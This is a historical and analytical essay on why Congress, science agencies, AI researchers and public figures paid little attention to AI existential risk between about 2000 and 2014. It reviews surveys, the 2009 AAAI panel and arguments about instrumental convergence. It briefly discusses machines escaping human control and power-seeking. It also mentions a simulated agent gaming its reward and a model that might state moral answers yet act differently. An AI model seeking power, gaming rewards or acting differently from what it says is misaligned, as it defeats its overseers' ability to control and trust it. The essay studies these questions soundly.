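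Peterson did better than Sherman. She had asked the committee to add to the bill a review of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. The Act ordered a one-time study of whether manufacturers could build materials and devices out of molecules that assemble themselves. This wasn't exactly what she wanted, and her testimony may not have been the reason for it. Still, she had asked for a review that a legislator could write into a bill in one sentence and a committee of scientists could finish. Sherman's question to the witnesses included no such request.

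Fisher and Mahajan call the clause on AI a "surprisingly specific reference" to scenarios in which machines surpass people or wipe them out. Their generous reading is that Congress was taking a precaution against a very uncertain but extremely serious possibility. Their cynical reading is that the clause was a "direct but empty concession" to popular worries, meant to calm them.

The hearing gives some support to both. Sherman appears to have been sincere, since he talked at length about intelligence when voters were unlikely to reward him for it. Most of his colleagues talked about avoiding a backlash, as did the administration. Six days after the signing, Philip Bond, the Commerce Department's undersecretary for technology, said that the government had to identify legitimate ethical issues early "as a business proposition". Members could have voted for the same clause for different reasons.

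The House Science Committee's vote on research funding is better evidence of how much it was willing to do. In fiscal year 2001 the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's academic research, had invited proposals on the societal implications of nanotechnology, but it received few and funded none. The committee voted down an amendment to the bill that would have reserved at least 5 percent of the program's money for research on societal and ethical implications. The Act authorized about $3.7 billion over four years, so 5 percent would have been roughly $185 million.

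The Act's list of duties, which includes the clause on AI, also requires the program to ensure American leadership in nanotechnology and to speed up its use by private companies. Fisher and Mahajan argue that Congress never settled how to move quickly and carefully at once. Peterson made a military case for speed in her written testimony, saying it would amount to "unilateral disarmament" if the United States and other democracies failed to develop advanced nanotechnology. An official who accepted this argument would have had trouble justifying a delay to guard against a danger decades away.

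### The study that left AI out

The law called for the study by June 10, 2005, but it appeared in 2006, as part of a review of the whole nanotechnology program. The committee that wrote it knew which topics the law required. The National Research Council's *Statement of Task*, an appendix to the review, reproduces all six, ending with AI.

Chapter 4 of the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), on responsible development, never mentions artificial intelligence. Most of it concerns toxicity. In two studies it describes, researchers put carbon nanotubes into the lungs of mice and rats and found toxic effects different from those of ordinary fine particles. The chapter then covers worker safety, American and European rules on chemicals, and technical standards. The committee opens the short section on ethical and social issues by conceding that these were "not a central issue"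 for it. It thought that "near-term and tangible" ethical concerns had yet to emerge. The chapter's only formal recommendation is for more research on environmental, health and safety effects.

The chapter comes closest to AI in a remark that nanotechnology is converging with biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, and that each brings its own issues. A reader already thinking about AI might take the remark to include it.

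The chapter omits self-copying machines and encryption as well as AI. The committee seems to have taken a largely speculative list and answered a different question, about the safety of materials that people were already making and breathing in. That question was worth answering because laboratory animals had been harmed, workers were handling the materials, and regulators could use the answers. The committee could also reasonably have written that superhuman AI was too remote to need guidelines, but the chapter gives no reason for leaving AI out. Congress therefore did not learn what the experts thought of the danger, or even whether they dismissed it.

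The committee had also held a workshop on responsible development in Washington on March 24 and 25, 2005. The National Research Council's published summaries cover sessions on toxicity, industrial standards, defense, human enhancement and public opinion, but include no talk about AI. George Khushf, a philosopher at the University of South Carolina, came closest to the subject. He described a public and private initiative that aimed to develop fast connections between brains and machines within 10 to 20 years. He said the "science-fiction-like character" of such projects made their ethics hard to specify, and that people who looked at each piece separately would miss the radical change that was coming. But his subject was improving humans, and he didn't discuss machines that might act against them.

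At the same workshop, Stephen Harper of Intel said that his company had been selling chips with features smaller than 100 nanometers for five years, and that the newest held up to 1.7 billion transistors. This was the most direct link available between nanotechnology and AI, because Joy and Hawking had both based their warnings on the steady improvement of computers. An engineer could have used it to raise AI without any science fiction, but Harper's talk was about protecting employees from new materials.

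The reading list after the workshop summaries includes Joy's essay, Crichton's novel, the transcript of the 2003 hearing, and Kurzweil's 1999 book, subtitled "When Computers Exceed Human Intelligence." The list doesn't prove that anyone read these works, but it does mean that the people who prepared the report had come across the idea, so ignorance is an unlikely reason for the idea's absence.

Two of the workshop's speakers had measured the public fears that worried Congress. Dietram Scheufele of the University of Wisconsin reported on a 2004 national survey of 706 people, who worried most about losing their privacy and least about self-replicating robots. Jane Macoubrie, who had run discussion groups on nanotechnology, found that participants' concerns came largely from experience with earlier products, and that at least two thirds did not trust government or industry leaders to manage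 the risks. The public did feel the distrust that Boehlert and Hall had feared, but it had little to do with science fiction. An official who had supported the clause on AI only to reassure the public could have concluded that people did not need reassurance about AI.

### Why no program followed

Lack of money explains less than the defeat of the 5 percent reserve suggests. By fiscal year 2006 the nanotechnology program was directing about 4 percent of its budget to ethical, legal and social research, according to the National Research Council, and another 3.7 percent to health and environmental research. The National Science Foundation had created two university centers to study nanotechnology in society. Agencies could have paid for many small projects on superhuman AI, but the law did not require them to fund any.

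The clause's wording made it easy to satisfy. Concerns had to be "considered", but Fisher and Mahajan point out that the Act does not settle who should consider them, to what end, or with what authority. An agency could comply by funding toxicology, museum exhibits and public meetings. No official had the job of thinking about AI, and none would have faced consequences for neglecting it.

Putting the clause in a nanotechnology law probably did more damage. The people who interpreted it were mostly chemists, toxicologists, materials companies and the officials who worked with them. They had urgent questions of their own and no special reason to know whether a machine could redesign itself. If Congress had put the same words into a law on computing research, agencies would have had to ask computer scientists, who would have had to address the idea even if they rejected it.

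The study was also a one-time effort. The Act required later reviews to check whether the program was adequately considering societal concerns, but it did not list AI again as a topic. After the committee passed over AI in 2006, the law did not require anyone to return to it, so someone in Congress would have had to ask. The clause was still in the Act after the amendments of December 2022.

Congress returned to the subject in 2007. A nanotechnology study for its Joint Economic Committee discussed the singularity, and Sherman gave a speech on the subject in December. Neither led to a program on AI risk, and Congress did not hold its first hearings on AI itself until 2016. Sherman's party was in the minority at the time of the 2003 hearing, which limited what he could do, but it controlled the House by December 2007, so minority status alone does not explain his lack of results. He was one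 member with an unusual interest, and he had no organized group behind him and no agency asking for the work.

The loss of Congress's own experts probably made AI risk easier to neglect, but it probably wasn't the main cause. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote reports on new technologies for congressional committees until Congress closed it in 1995, five years before Joy's essay. Its staff answered to the members who requested the reports, so Sherman or Boehlert might have found it easier to send back a draft that skipped one of six topics. But Congress found a substitute in 2003, when it chose one of the country's most respected scientific bodies and told it in writing to look at AI. The Office of Technology Assessment would have consulted many of the same kinds of experts, and they might have steered it toward toxicity too.

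### Britain and the United Nations

Britain responded to the nanotechnology scare in a similar way. Colvin told the House committee that campaign groups had brought the issue to the highest levels of government in England. In 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published a report on nanotechnology. The National Research Council's account of that report focuses on a proposal for research into toxic effects. The British government at first agreed that more research was necessary but didn't lay out a plan, and in December 2005 it published a report on the potential risks of nanoparticles. Gray goo had helped get nanotechnology into the newspapers, but British and American officials focused on particles that scientists could test on animals.

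British emergency planning had no obvious place for AI risk either. The government first published its National Risk Register in 2008, to cover emergencies such as floods, pandemics and terrorist attacks that might happen within about five years. That horizon would exclude any danger expected decades later, however severe. Even an official who fully accepted Kurzweil's testimony, including his date of 2029, would have had no reason to list superhuman AI.

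When UN documents mentioned existential risks, they usually meant nuclear war. Boyd and Wilson (2020) counted 97 such mentions, of which 67 were about nuclear war and the other 30 covered all other dangers, including AI. Diplomats may worry about a danger without calling it existential, but wording alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Governments had nuclear treaties, and their inspectors and permanent delegations produced documents about nuclear weapons every year, while nobody at the UN had a comparable job for AI.

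## AI researchers as gatekeepers, and whether it was reasonable to trust them

A member of Congress, foundation president or newspaper editor who heard in 2005 that machines might one day escape human control would have needed to ask an expert, most likely a well-known AI researcher. Most researchers would probably have answered that the idea was far-fetched or that they had not thought about it much, and either answer would normally have ended the inquiry.

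Computer scientists who were not worried about AI could have very different reasons. Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington and an editor of an AI journal, said he was not worried about whether AI would be friendly. He thought making a system reasonably intelligent was so hard that making it friendly would be fairly easy by comparison. The theoretical computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2009) wrote in *The Singularity* that people think in ways computers never can. Halevy was guessing, as an engineer, which problem was harder, whereas Fortnow was stating a belief about the human mind that several of his readers disputed at once. Fortnow's knowledge of computing gave that belief little extra weight, but nobody could have told this from a one-line answer.

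### Why researchers avoided talk of human-level AI

AI research began in the 1950s with the idea that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence, and researchers soon promised human-level machines within a few decades, as the philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016) recount in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. The machines did not arrive, and the field went through periods of lost funding and credibility that researchers call "AI winters".

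*AI winter* traces the term to a debate at the 1984 meeting of the field's American professional society. Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky, who had lived through the funding cuts of the 1970s, warned there of a chain reaction in which pessimism spreads from researchers to the press, funders make severe cuts, and serious research ends. Three years later the market for Lisp machines, computers built to run AI programs, collapsed. In 1988 the Strategic Computing Initiative, a US military program, canceled new spending on AI.

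The historian Thomas Haigh thinks the first AI winter is usually exaggerated. According to a summary by TWiT, a technology podcast network, he argues that the funding cuts of the 1970s hurt a few elite laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, while membership and conference attendance grew across the field. Even if he is right, the winters may have mattered a good deal for the debate on AI risk, because a senator's staff were most likely to call those laboratories, and the senior people there remembered what had happened the last time AI researchers promised too much.

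Researchers responded by working on narrower problems. By 2012, according to Müller and Bostrom, human-level AI was only a distant guiding idea for most of them, and the small minority who pursued it directly used a separate label, "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). David Krueger, who works in the field, writes in *Facing ai extinction*, a 2023 magazine comment, that after several rounds of hype most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded. The narrower work went well, and *Between the Booms*, a history of the period in Communications of the ACM, has a subtitle to the effect that AI became more interesting once people stopped caring about it. A researcher who had spent twenty years learning not to make big claims about AI was unlikely to welcome the claim that it might end humanity.

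The results before 2012 also gave an honest expert little reason for alarm. Bart Selman explains in *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, that researchers had built many reasoning and planning methods on the assumption that something else would supply the machine with perceptions. Nothing did, because robots could not really see or hear. He describes even Stanley, the Stanford car that won a desert race for robots in 2005, as driving "blind". Krueger remembers a professor introducing him to deep learning, which trains many-layered networks of simple artificial neurons, in a five-minute lecture in the summer of 2009. The lecture ended with the conventional wisdom that such networks didn't work. A leader who read a magazine instead of consulting experts would have got much the same impression. In 2006 *Skeptic* published *A.I. Gone Awry* by Kassan, a computer scientist, with the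 subtitle "The Futile Quest for Artificial Intelligence".

### The AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009

The profession did examine the danger once as a body. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI, which he and Selman chaired. It would have been hard to assemble a more qualified group of AI researchers. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, counting the chairs. They included Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon, Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanley team, and Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who later became two of the best-known public skeptics about AI risk.

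The attendee list includes nobody from the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute. Wallach and Allen (2009), in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, found it interesting that there was also nobody from their own field, machine ethics, which studies how to make machines behave morally.

The panel split into three groups, one on the pace of AI, public concerns and control, one on disruptive advances in the shorter term, and one on ethics and law. The members talked by email and phone for several months, and 19 of them, including the chairs, met on February 21 and 22, 2009, at Asilomar in California. Biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA, and the chairs, Horvitz and Selman, liked the association. But in their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), they also stressed how different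 the situations were. The biologists had met during a moratorium on their own research, after a sudden advance, whereas AI scientists openly called their field's progress "somewhat disappointing".

On the advocates' main concern, the chairs reported "overall skepticism" about a coming singularity, a large-scale loss of human control over intelligent systems, and an intelligence explosion, in which computers design ever more intelligent computers. The group on control suggested telling people outside the field about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and directing their attention to shorter-term problems that somebody could act on.

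The rest of the report is less dismissive. The panel thought more research on understanding and verifying the behavior of complex systems would be valuable, to minimize surprises. Some members also wanted technical work to define an intelligence explosion properly and estimate how likely it was, which suggests they did not consider the question settled.

The report's main weakness is that it gives almost no reasons for scientists' comfort beyond the slow pace of the field, even though the group on control wanted scientists to share "the rationale" for it. The report describes the worry as one held by lay people and spread by science fiction. Panelists reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, but the only writers the report names are Kurzweil and the novelist Isaac Asimov. It does not mention the argument about badly specified goals, so readers could not tell whether the panel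 had rejected it or never discussed it.

The summary also left out that David McAllester, the computer scientist in Chicago who chaired the group on control, disagreed with it. He told Fortnow that July that machines might surpass people within a couple of decades and would definitely do so eventually. When asked later about the reassuring passage, he said that many people had supported the wording, but that he personally thought nobody should dismiss the possibility of a chain reaction of self-improving AI in the next few decades. He added that he was trying his hardest to produce one. Horvitz, too, admitted to an interviewer that he had "mixed feelings", although he compared the idea of an office assistant program taking over the world to a kite evolving into a 747.

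The public heard about the panel before the interim report came out in August. The program of IJCAI (2009), the field's main international conference, shows a one-hour briefing in Pasadena on July 15 with the chairs and six other members. The heads of the other two groups were listed as speakers, but McAllester was not. About ten days later the *New York Times* ran a front-page story on the panel, "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", and *New Scientist* followed with an article about the worst that could happen. Fortnow thought the *Times* article read "a bit like a bad science fiction story". A legislator who saw only the headline would have thought that scientists were worried, and would have needed the report to learn that they were not.

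Neither version led to much. The chairs called their report interim, and it still had that title when a book on the singularity reprinted it three years later (Horvitz and Selman 2012, *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*). A reply printed with it argued that the singularity was unlike climate change because more and more people would join the effort over time, "mostly for happy reasons", and there was no need for lone voices to call for help. Selman later recalled a general feeling in 2009 that the subject deserved careful study but no urgent action. He said the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped".

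The panel shows that some of the field's leaders had at least considered a version of the danger by 2009, but it shows much less about whether they had good answers.

### What researchers said in surveys

Bostrom and Vincent Müller ran a more systematic test between November 2012 and the spring of 2013. They sent a short online questionnaire to about 550 people in four groups. Two groups had attended conferences that Müller, Bostrom or both had organized, one on the philosophy and theory of AI and the other on AGI. The other two were the members of the Greek association for AI and the 100 most-cited living AI authors. Bostrom and Müller asked when there would be a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They then asked respondents to assume that such a machine would eventually exist, and to divide 100 percent probability among five outcomes for humanity, from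 "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance of the machine | Average probability of "on balance bad" | Average probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 17% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 12% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 13% | 6% |
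| 100 most-cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 13% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 13% | 18% |

Across all the groups, the median respondent gave a 10 percent chance of such a machine by 2022 and a 90 percent chance by 2075. The most-cited authors gave a median probability of 50 percent that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of reaching that level, while respondents at the AGI conferences gave a median of 90 percent.

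The sample is biased because 72 of the 170 replies came from people at the AGI conferences, who had chosen to attend meetings about a goal that most researchers avoided. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, pointed out that only 29 of the respondents were leading experts by the survey's own measure. The overall figure of 18 percent for catastrophe therefore mostly reflects whom Müller and Bostrom asked. The 8 percent from the most-cited authors is a better guide to what an expert consulted by a leader would have thought.

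Even that figure may be off, because people who found the subject silly had little reason to reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, refused and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". To check for this problem, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 people who had not answered, 17 of them from the most-cited group, and pressed them by personal email. Three replied. The two from the most-cited group expected the machine sooner than their colleagues did, but two replies are too few to show whether the results were skewed. The survey does show that at least some eminent researchers put the chance of catastrophe well above zero. Dafoe and Russell (2016) report in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that more than half of the most-cited researchers who replied gave at least a 15 percent chance to a bad or extremely bad outcome.

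Earlier polls give a mixed picture. Around 1972, Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, polled 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called the risk negligible, and most of the rest called it "substantial". In 2006, the organizers of a conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary asked the audience when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 people, 50 answered "never" and another 50 said it would take more than 50 years. Simulating every aspect of intelligence is a higher bar than doing most jobs, so the two surveys don't prove that opinion changed between 2006 and 2013. But a leader who consulted that audience in 2006 would have been reassured.

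Researchers' public statements in these years were calmer than their anonymous answers. One likely reason is that the questionnaire required them to assume success and consider what would follow, which few people had asked them to do. More recent surveys also suggest that many researchers had not studied the argument. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea, central to the case for AI risk, that machines with very different goals would all pursue things like survival and resources. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas.

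Field's result doesn't prove that ignorance of a danger makes people less worried about it, since people who find a danger implausible have little reason to read about it. Also, only about 10 percent of the people he invited took part. But if most experts in his sample could not explain the idea in the 2020s, after years of public argument, it is hard to believe that many could have in 2005.

Concern was not confined to people who attend AGI conferences. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger survey, of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. According to Field's summary, roughly 40 percent of respondents put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10 percent. Opinion may have shifted a lot in the decade between the surveys, so this result cannot show what the same people would have answered in 2005.

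### Stuart Russell and his colleagues

In 2013 Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley, began to speak publicly about the danger, at a panel during the IJCAI conference. The next year he wrote a newspaper article about it with Hawking and others. Russell had co-written the standard AI textbook, which about 1,200 universities used. Leaders who had dismissed the warning because it came from philosophers and bloggers could no longer do so for that reason, since a central figure in the field was now making it too.

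Krueger, who began a master's degree in deep learning at the University of Montreal in 2013, remembers people in his part of the field dismissing Russell, despite his standing, as a representative of "good old-fashioned AI", the approaches that came before machine learning. Deep learning had just started to win competitions after years as an underdog, and as Krueger tells it, its leaders did not want to hear that success might be dangerous. He recalls Yoshua Bengio, one of his supervisors, blaming the worry on people reading too much science fiction. Bengio soon softened his position and later became a prominent advocate for taking the danger seriously. Andrew Ng compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

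Krueger had expected that his new colleagues either had good reasons for calm, looked forward to machines replacing humanity, or hadn't really thought about it. He found that a few did look forward to being replaced, but most hadn't thought much about the matter. When he told his labmates over drinks that a superhuman AI would probably "eat the earth", they looked at him as if he were crazy.

All of this comes from the memory of one participant, who wrote it down about ten years later or more, after spending those years arguing with the people he describes. He admits he doesn't remember the conversation over drinks very well. His stories also start in 2013, at the end of the period, and come mostly from one laboratory. But they agree with Selman's recollection that the warnings seemed alarmist, and with McAllester's complaint that most computer science academics dismissed any talk of real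 success in AI.

Other researchers took the danger seriously. *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (Alexander 2015) lists some of them to rebut news stories claiming that "real" AI researchers were not worried. The list includes McAllester and Shane Legg, a cofounder of the AI company DeepMind. Legg wrote in his doctoral dissertation that a superintelligent machine would come close to "absolute power" and that careful preparation might avert disaster. Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision in London, had taken the singularity seriously since 2006, but felt that admitting this to other scientists was risky. Russell reported that senior people who had never shown any concern in public were telling him privately that the field needed to take the issue seriously.

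Alexander chose these people because they were concerned, so his list cannot show how common their view was. It does show that the answer a leader received depended partly on which researcher they happened to ask. A donor who called McAllester would have heard about an "incredibly dangerous scenario", but donors had no particular reason to call him. A donor who asked the president of the professional society would have received the panel's report.

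### Whether it was reasonable to defer

Leaders have to rely on experts for most technical questions, and would make worse decisions without them. Congress and large foundations hear from many people who are sure they have found a neglected catastrophe. On AI, the best-qualified scientists had convened a panel and reported that the danger was unlikely. A few outsiders, such as the charity analyst Holden Karnofsky in 2012, worked through the argument themselves, but that took more time than most legislators had.

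The field's own record also supported caution. Müller and Bostrom mention that predictions of human-level AI tend to put it about 25 years away, no matter when they are made. Someone who had heard this in 1970 and again in 1995 could reasonably discount it in 2005. The best machines of the time gave no contrary evidence, since they still could not reliably recognize a chair.

It was also unclear what a convinced leader should have done. Selman admits that the field did not predict the deep learning breakthrough of 2012 and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks. When Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches would contribute most to human-level machines, 48 percent of respondents chose cognitive science and 40 percent chose neural networks, with several other methods close behind. A government that set up a safety program in 2005 might therefore have spent much of its money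 studying the wrong kind of machine. Selman also contrasted AI researchers with the biologists of 1975, who could reduce the danger by physically containing their experiments and banning some of them. AI had no obvious equivalent to these measures. This uncertainty seems to be the best reason for inaction, because it holds even if the danger was real.

Dafoe and Russell made the main points on the other side in 2016, in a reply to Etzioni. He had surveyed researchers, found that 67.5 percent expected superintelligence to take more than 25 years, and concluded that it was beyond the foreseeable horizon. They answered that by this logic people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. If a problem may take decades to solve, there is no reason to wait just because it is decades away. They also recalled that on September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the leading nuclear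 physicist of his time, dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction within a day. That example was picked because the expert was wrong, so it shows that confident experts can be badly mistaken about their own field, but not how often they are.

The surveys are a stronger reply. A leader who properly deferred to experts would have adopted their actual estimates, and the most-cited authors who answered put the chance of catastrophe at 8 percent on average if human-level machines arrived. Posner had thought a particle-accelerator accident worth careful analysis at a far lower estimated probability. Physicists had calculated the limits he used, whereas the 8 percent is an average of guesses, so the numbers aren't equally reliable. Even so, 8 percent is far from the "low likelihood" the panel wanted to publicize.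 Leaders of the 2000s can't be blamed for missing these figures, though, because Müller and Bostrom first published them in 2014.

AI researchers also had a stake in the answer. Horvitz set up a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford in 2014. His plan for it, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014), listed the loss of control of AI systems as a topic. He also asked whether anxiety about this, which some considered premature, might slow or shut down important research. That was a legitimate question, particularly from someone who believed that delays in using AI in medicine were already causing deaths. But someone worried about the field's funding is not a neutral judge of whether the field is dangerous. The advocates were not neutral either, since their institutes depended on donors who believed in the danger. And telling funders that human-level AI was a very long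 way off did little to promote researchers' work. Self-interest probably affected how forcefully researchers spoke more than what they believed.

Most leaders before 2012 could reasonably accept the experts' view that the danger was distant and uncertain, but concluding that nobody needed to work on it was less reasonable. The panel had recommended research on verifying the behavior of complex systems, and some of its members wanted to study the intelligence explosion itself, so a foundation that trusted the panel completely could have funded both.

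### Whether the argument was good enough

Leaders may also have ignored the argument because it was weak. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes the most detailed recent case that it is. He grants that things like survival and resources could help a machine achieve almost any goal, but argues that it doesn't follow that the machine will pursue them, let alone so far that it permanently disempowers humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Advocates of the argument need to show that a machine would care about almost nothing else.

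They usually reply that people are bad at specifying goals. Thorstad accepts that people make such mistakes. In one case, researchers rewarded a simulated gardener for having few visibly dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. But he doubts that these mistakes will grow into catastrophes as machines become more capable, because a system that understands human morality should also understand what its makers meant. When he asked GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up a search for a cure for cancer, it refused and gave the right moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a system can describe the right action in a conversation and still do something else when working toward a goal.

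Thorstad also examines a 2021 attempt by Alexander Turner and colleagues to prove the point mathematically. They define the power of a situation roughly as how well an agent can expect to do from there, averaged over the goals it might have. A machine that is switched off stays off, so it has no further options. If the values that any set of goals assigns to outcomes are shuffled, at least as many of the shuffled versions favor staying on as favor switching off, and usually more. Thorstad objects that nobody produces a machine's goals by shuffling. He points out that it isn't luck that most people would rather help an old woman across the street than harm her, even though there are many more ways to harm her.

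Thorstad's paper can explain only part of the inattention of the 2000s. Some of his evidence comes from language models that did not exist then, and the AAAI panel's report contains no objection of this kind. But a careful reader could already have found the gap between what would be useful to a machine and what it would do regardless of the consequences, and some people who dismissed the argument may have sensed that gap without stating it. Thorstad holds that today's level of political concern, which includes summits and legislation, needs an equally strong argument to support it. The advocates of the 2000s were mostly asking for research, which a much weaker argument could justify. In 2005, a foundation could have paid a few skeptical philosophers to look for flaws in the argument, and might have had something like Thorstad's paper twenty years earlier.

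## Ridicule, science fiction and the cost of speaking first

A leader in 2005 who found the case for AI risk plausible had to decide whether to say so. Andrew Davison, the robot vision professor in London, thought it risky even to admit to other scientists that he took the singularity seriously, and a senator or the head of a large company had a bigger reputation to protect. When many people feel this way, each may wait for someone else to speak first, and their silence can make them seem indifferent even if they are worried.

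### How a worried group can stay silent

The sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) studies choices between two options, such as joining a riot or staying out of it, where what each person stands to gain or lose depends on how many others have joined. Each person has a threshold, which is the number or share of others who must act before that person has more to gain than to lose by acting, and so joins them. Someone with strong convictions and little to lose has a low threshold, and someone who would never join has a threshold of 100 percent.

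In his main example, 100 people are standing in a square. Their thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 will riot alone and breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees this and joins in, those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would join in, because everybody else would need to see at least two rioters. The average threshold would have risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

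Macy and Evtushenko (2020) give the general rule in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*. The riot spreads to everyone only if, for every number L from 0 to 99, more than L people have thresholds of L or less. The original crowd meets this condition, since two people have thresholds of 1 or less, three have thresholds of 2 or less, and so on. In the altered crowd, only one person has a threshold of 1 or less, so the riot stops after one person.

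Granovetter also showed how to calculate the outcome for any crowd. Let r(t) be the share of people who have acted by time t, and F(x) the share whose threshold is x or lower. Then r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], and the process stops when F(r) = r. He applied this to a hypothetical crowd of 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation, a measure of how much the thresholds vary, is below about 12.2, the riot never grows past about six people, but just above that figure nearly everyone joins.

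Granovetter concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". His two crowds are almost identical, but he suggested that newspapers would describe the first as radicals and the second as solid citizens who looked on while a "demented troublemaker" broke a window. By the same reasoning, the silence of a hundred senators about AI risk is weak evidence of what each of them believed.

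### Applying the model to public figures

For a public figure, acting would mean saying openly that AI might destroy humanity or take over. Joy did so in 2000, when few people of similar fame had, so he resembles the person with threshold 0. Hawking followed in 2001, Rees in 2003 and Posner in 2004. The simplest version of the model fits this record poorly, because anyone who was waiting for only two or three well-known people to speak should have joined these four after 2004.

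Hawking's and Joy's warnings about AI may not have prompted others to speak because people could not easily see who had already done so. The warnings had partly reached the public as stories about genetics and nanotechnology, so a worried executive in 2005 might have known of only one public figure who had spoken before, or none.

People may also be influenced more by some of those who acted before them than by others. Granovetter imagined a man who would join a riot once half of a crowd of 100 had joined. With 48 people rioting, he would normally stay out. But he has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of whom are rioting, and he gives friends twice the weight of strangers. His weighted count is 63 out of 120, or 52.5 percent, so he joins. A senator would probably have paid more attention to other senators than to a physicist or an astronomer, but Sherman was almost the only member of Congress talking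 about superhuman intelligence.

Macy and Evtushenko's simulations suggest that a small gap in people's thresholds cannot explain a long silence. Their simulated people usually follow their thresholds but occasionally act early or hold back. At the lower of the two noise levels, they depart from their thresholds about 3 percent of the time on average, which can be enough to restart a riot that would otherwise have stalled. Real people are at least that erratic, so one missing person could hardly have kept everyone else quiet from 2000 to 2013. Steps in a simulation don't correspond to years, so this is only tentative evidence that many people had high thresholds or weren't worried.

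To confirm that thresholds explain the silence, a historian would need letters, diaries or private donations from before 2014 that show well-known people worrying about AI and, ideally, fearing to be the first to say so. Those people would then have to speak up soon after others did, without having learned anything new about AI in the meantime. That last condition is the hardest to check, because people who act together may be reacting to the same event rather than to each other. Granovetter borrows Max Weber's example of people on a street who all put up their umbrellas when it starts to rain, each reacting mostly to the rain. Famous people issued a run of warnings about AI in 2014, soon after deep learning began winning competitions, so they may have been reacting to the technology, to each other or to both.

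Granovetter says the model would be of little use if most thresholds were at 0 or 100 percent, because then hardly anyone's behavior would depend on anyone else's. That could easily be true here. If most senators thought superhuman AI was nonsense, no number of physicists speaking out would have changed what they said.

The model can be tested when the records are good enough. Granovetter describes a study by David Dozier, who knew the month in which each woman in 23 Korean villages first used family planning. Dozier used 18 villages to learn which kinds of women adopted it early, then predicted adoption in the other five. Once those characteristics explained a little more than half of the variation in thresholds, his predictions were far better than those of standard methods, although Granovetter warns that some of the characteristics could not have been measured in advance. Nobody can repeat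 this for AI risk, because there was only one case and there is no record of who was privately worried.

Granovetter uses the sociologist Robert Merton's term "pluralistic ignorance" for the situation that advocates suspected. People who have made up their minds hide it because they think they are in a small minority, so others who would have followed them never find out. Russell's report that senior researchers were privately telling him to take the danger seriously fits this well, as does Davison's caution, but both are anecdotes about scientists. There is even less evidence for legislators, donors and heads of government.

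### Evidence of stigma

Reporters, the House Science Committee and the AAAI panel all connected AI risk with science fiction in these years, and the habit has lasted. In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a later study of stories about AI, almost all the participants said superintelligence was better suited to fiction than to reality. One complained about people who treat robot vacuum cleaners as a first step toward superintelligence.

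Comparing an idea to fiction can be an insult, but it can also be shorthand for a real objection, such as that nobody knows how to build the technology. Nor does the comparison necessarily silence people. Posner, for example, cheerfully used *The Matrix*.

People also associated AI risk with Kurzweil, whom *Fortune* had suggested in 2007 might be the "nuttiest" futurist on earth. His name could still count against an argument nearly twenty years later, when one of the AI experts Field surveyed complained that a text on rapid AI progress "smells strongly of the same bullshit thinking that Kurzweil used". The respondent argued that a chip would not be intelligent just because it had as many transistors as a brain has neurons. The remark is partly contempt and partly fair criticism, and it is hard to say how much the contempt added.

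Citing the early advocates would have added little to anyone's credibility. A politician who cited the Singularity Institute would have had to explain its name, its transhumanist roots and its self-taught founder to reporters. That might have put people off, but no leader seems to have given it as a reason for keeping quiet.

Speaking seems to have done very famous people little harm, since Rees, Posner and Hawking all kept their standing. But all three had unusually secure positions, and a junior minister who made AI risk a personal cause might have fared much worse. People can also keep quiet because they overestimate the harm, and the model would apply equally to them.

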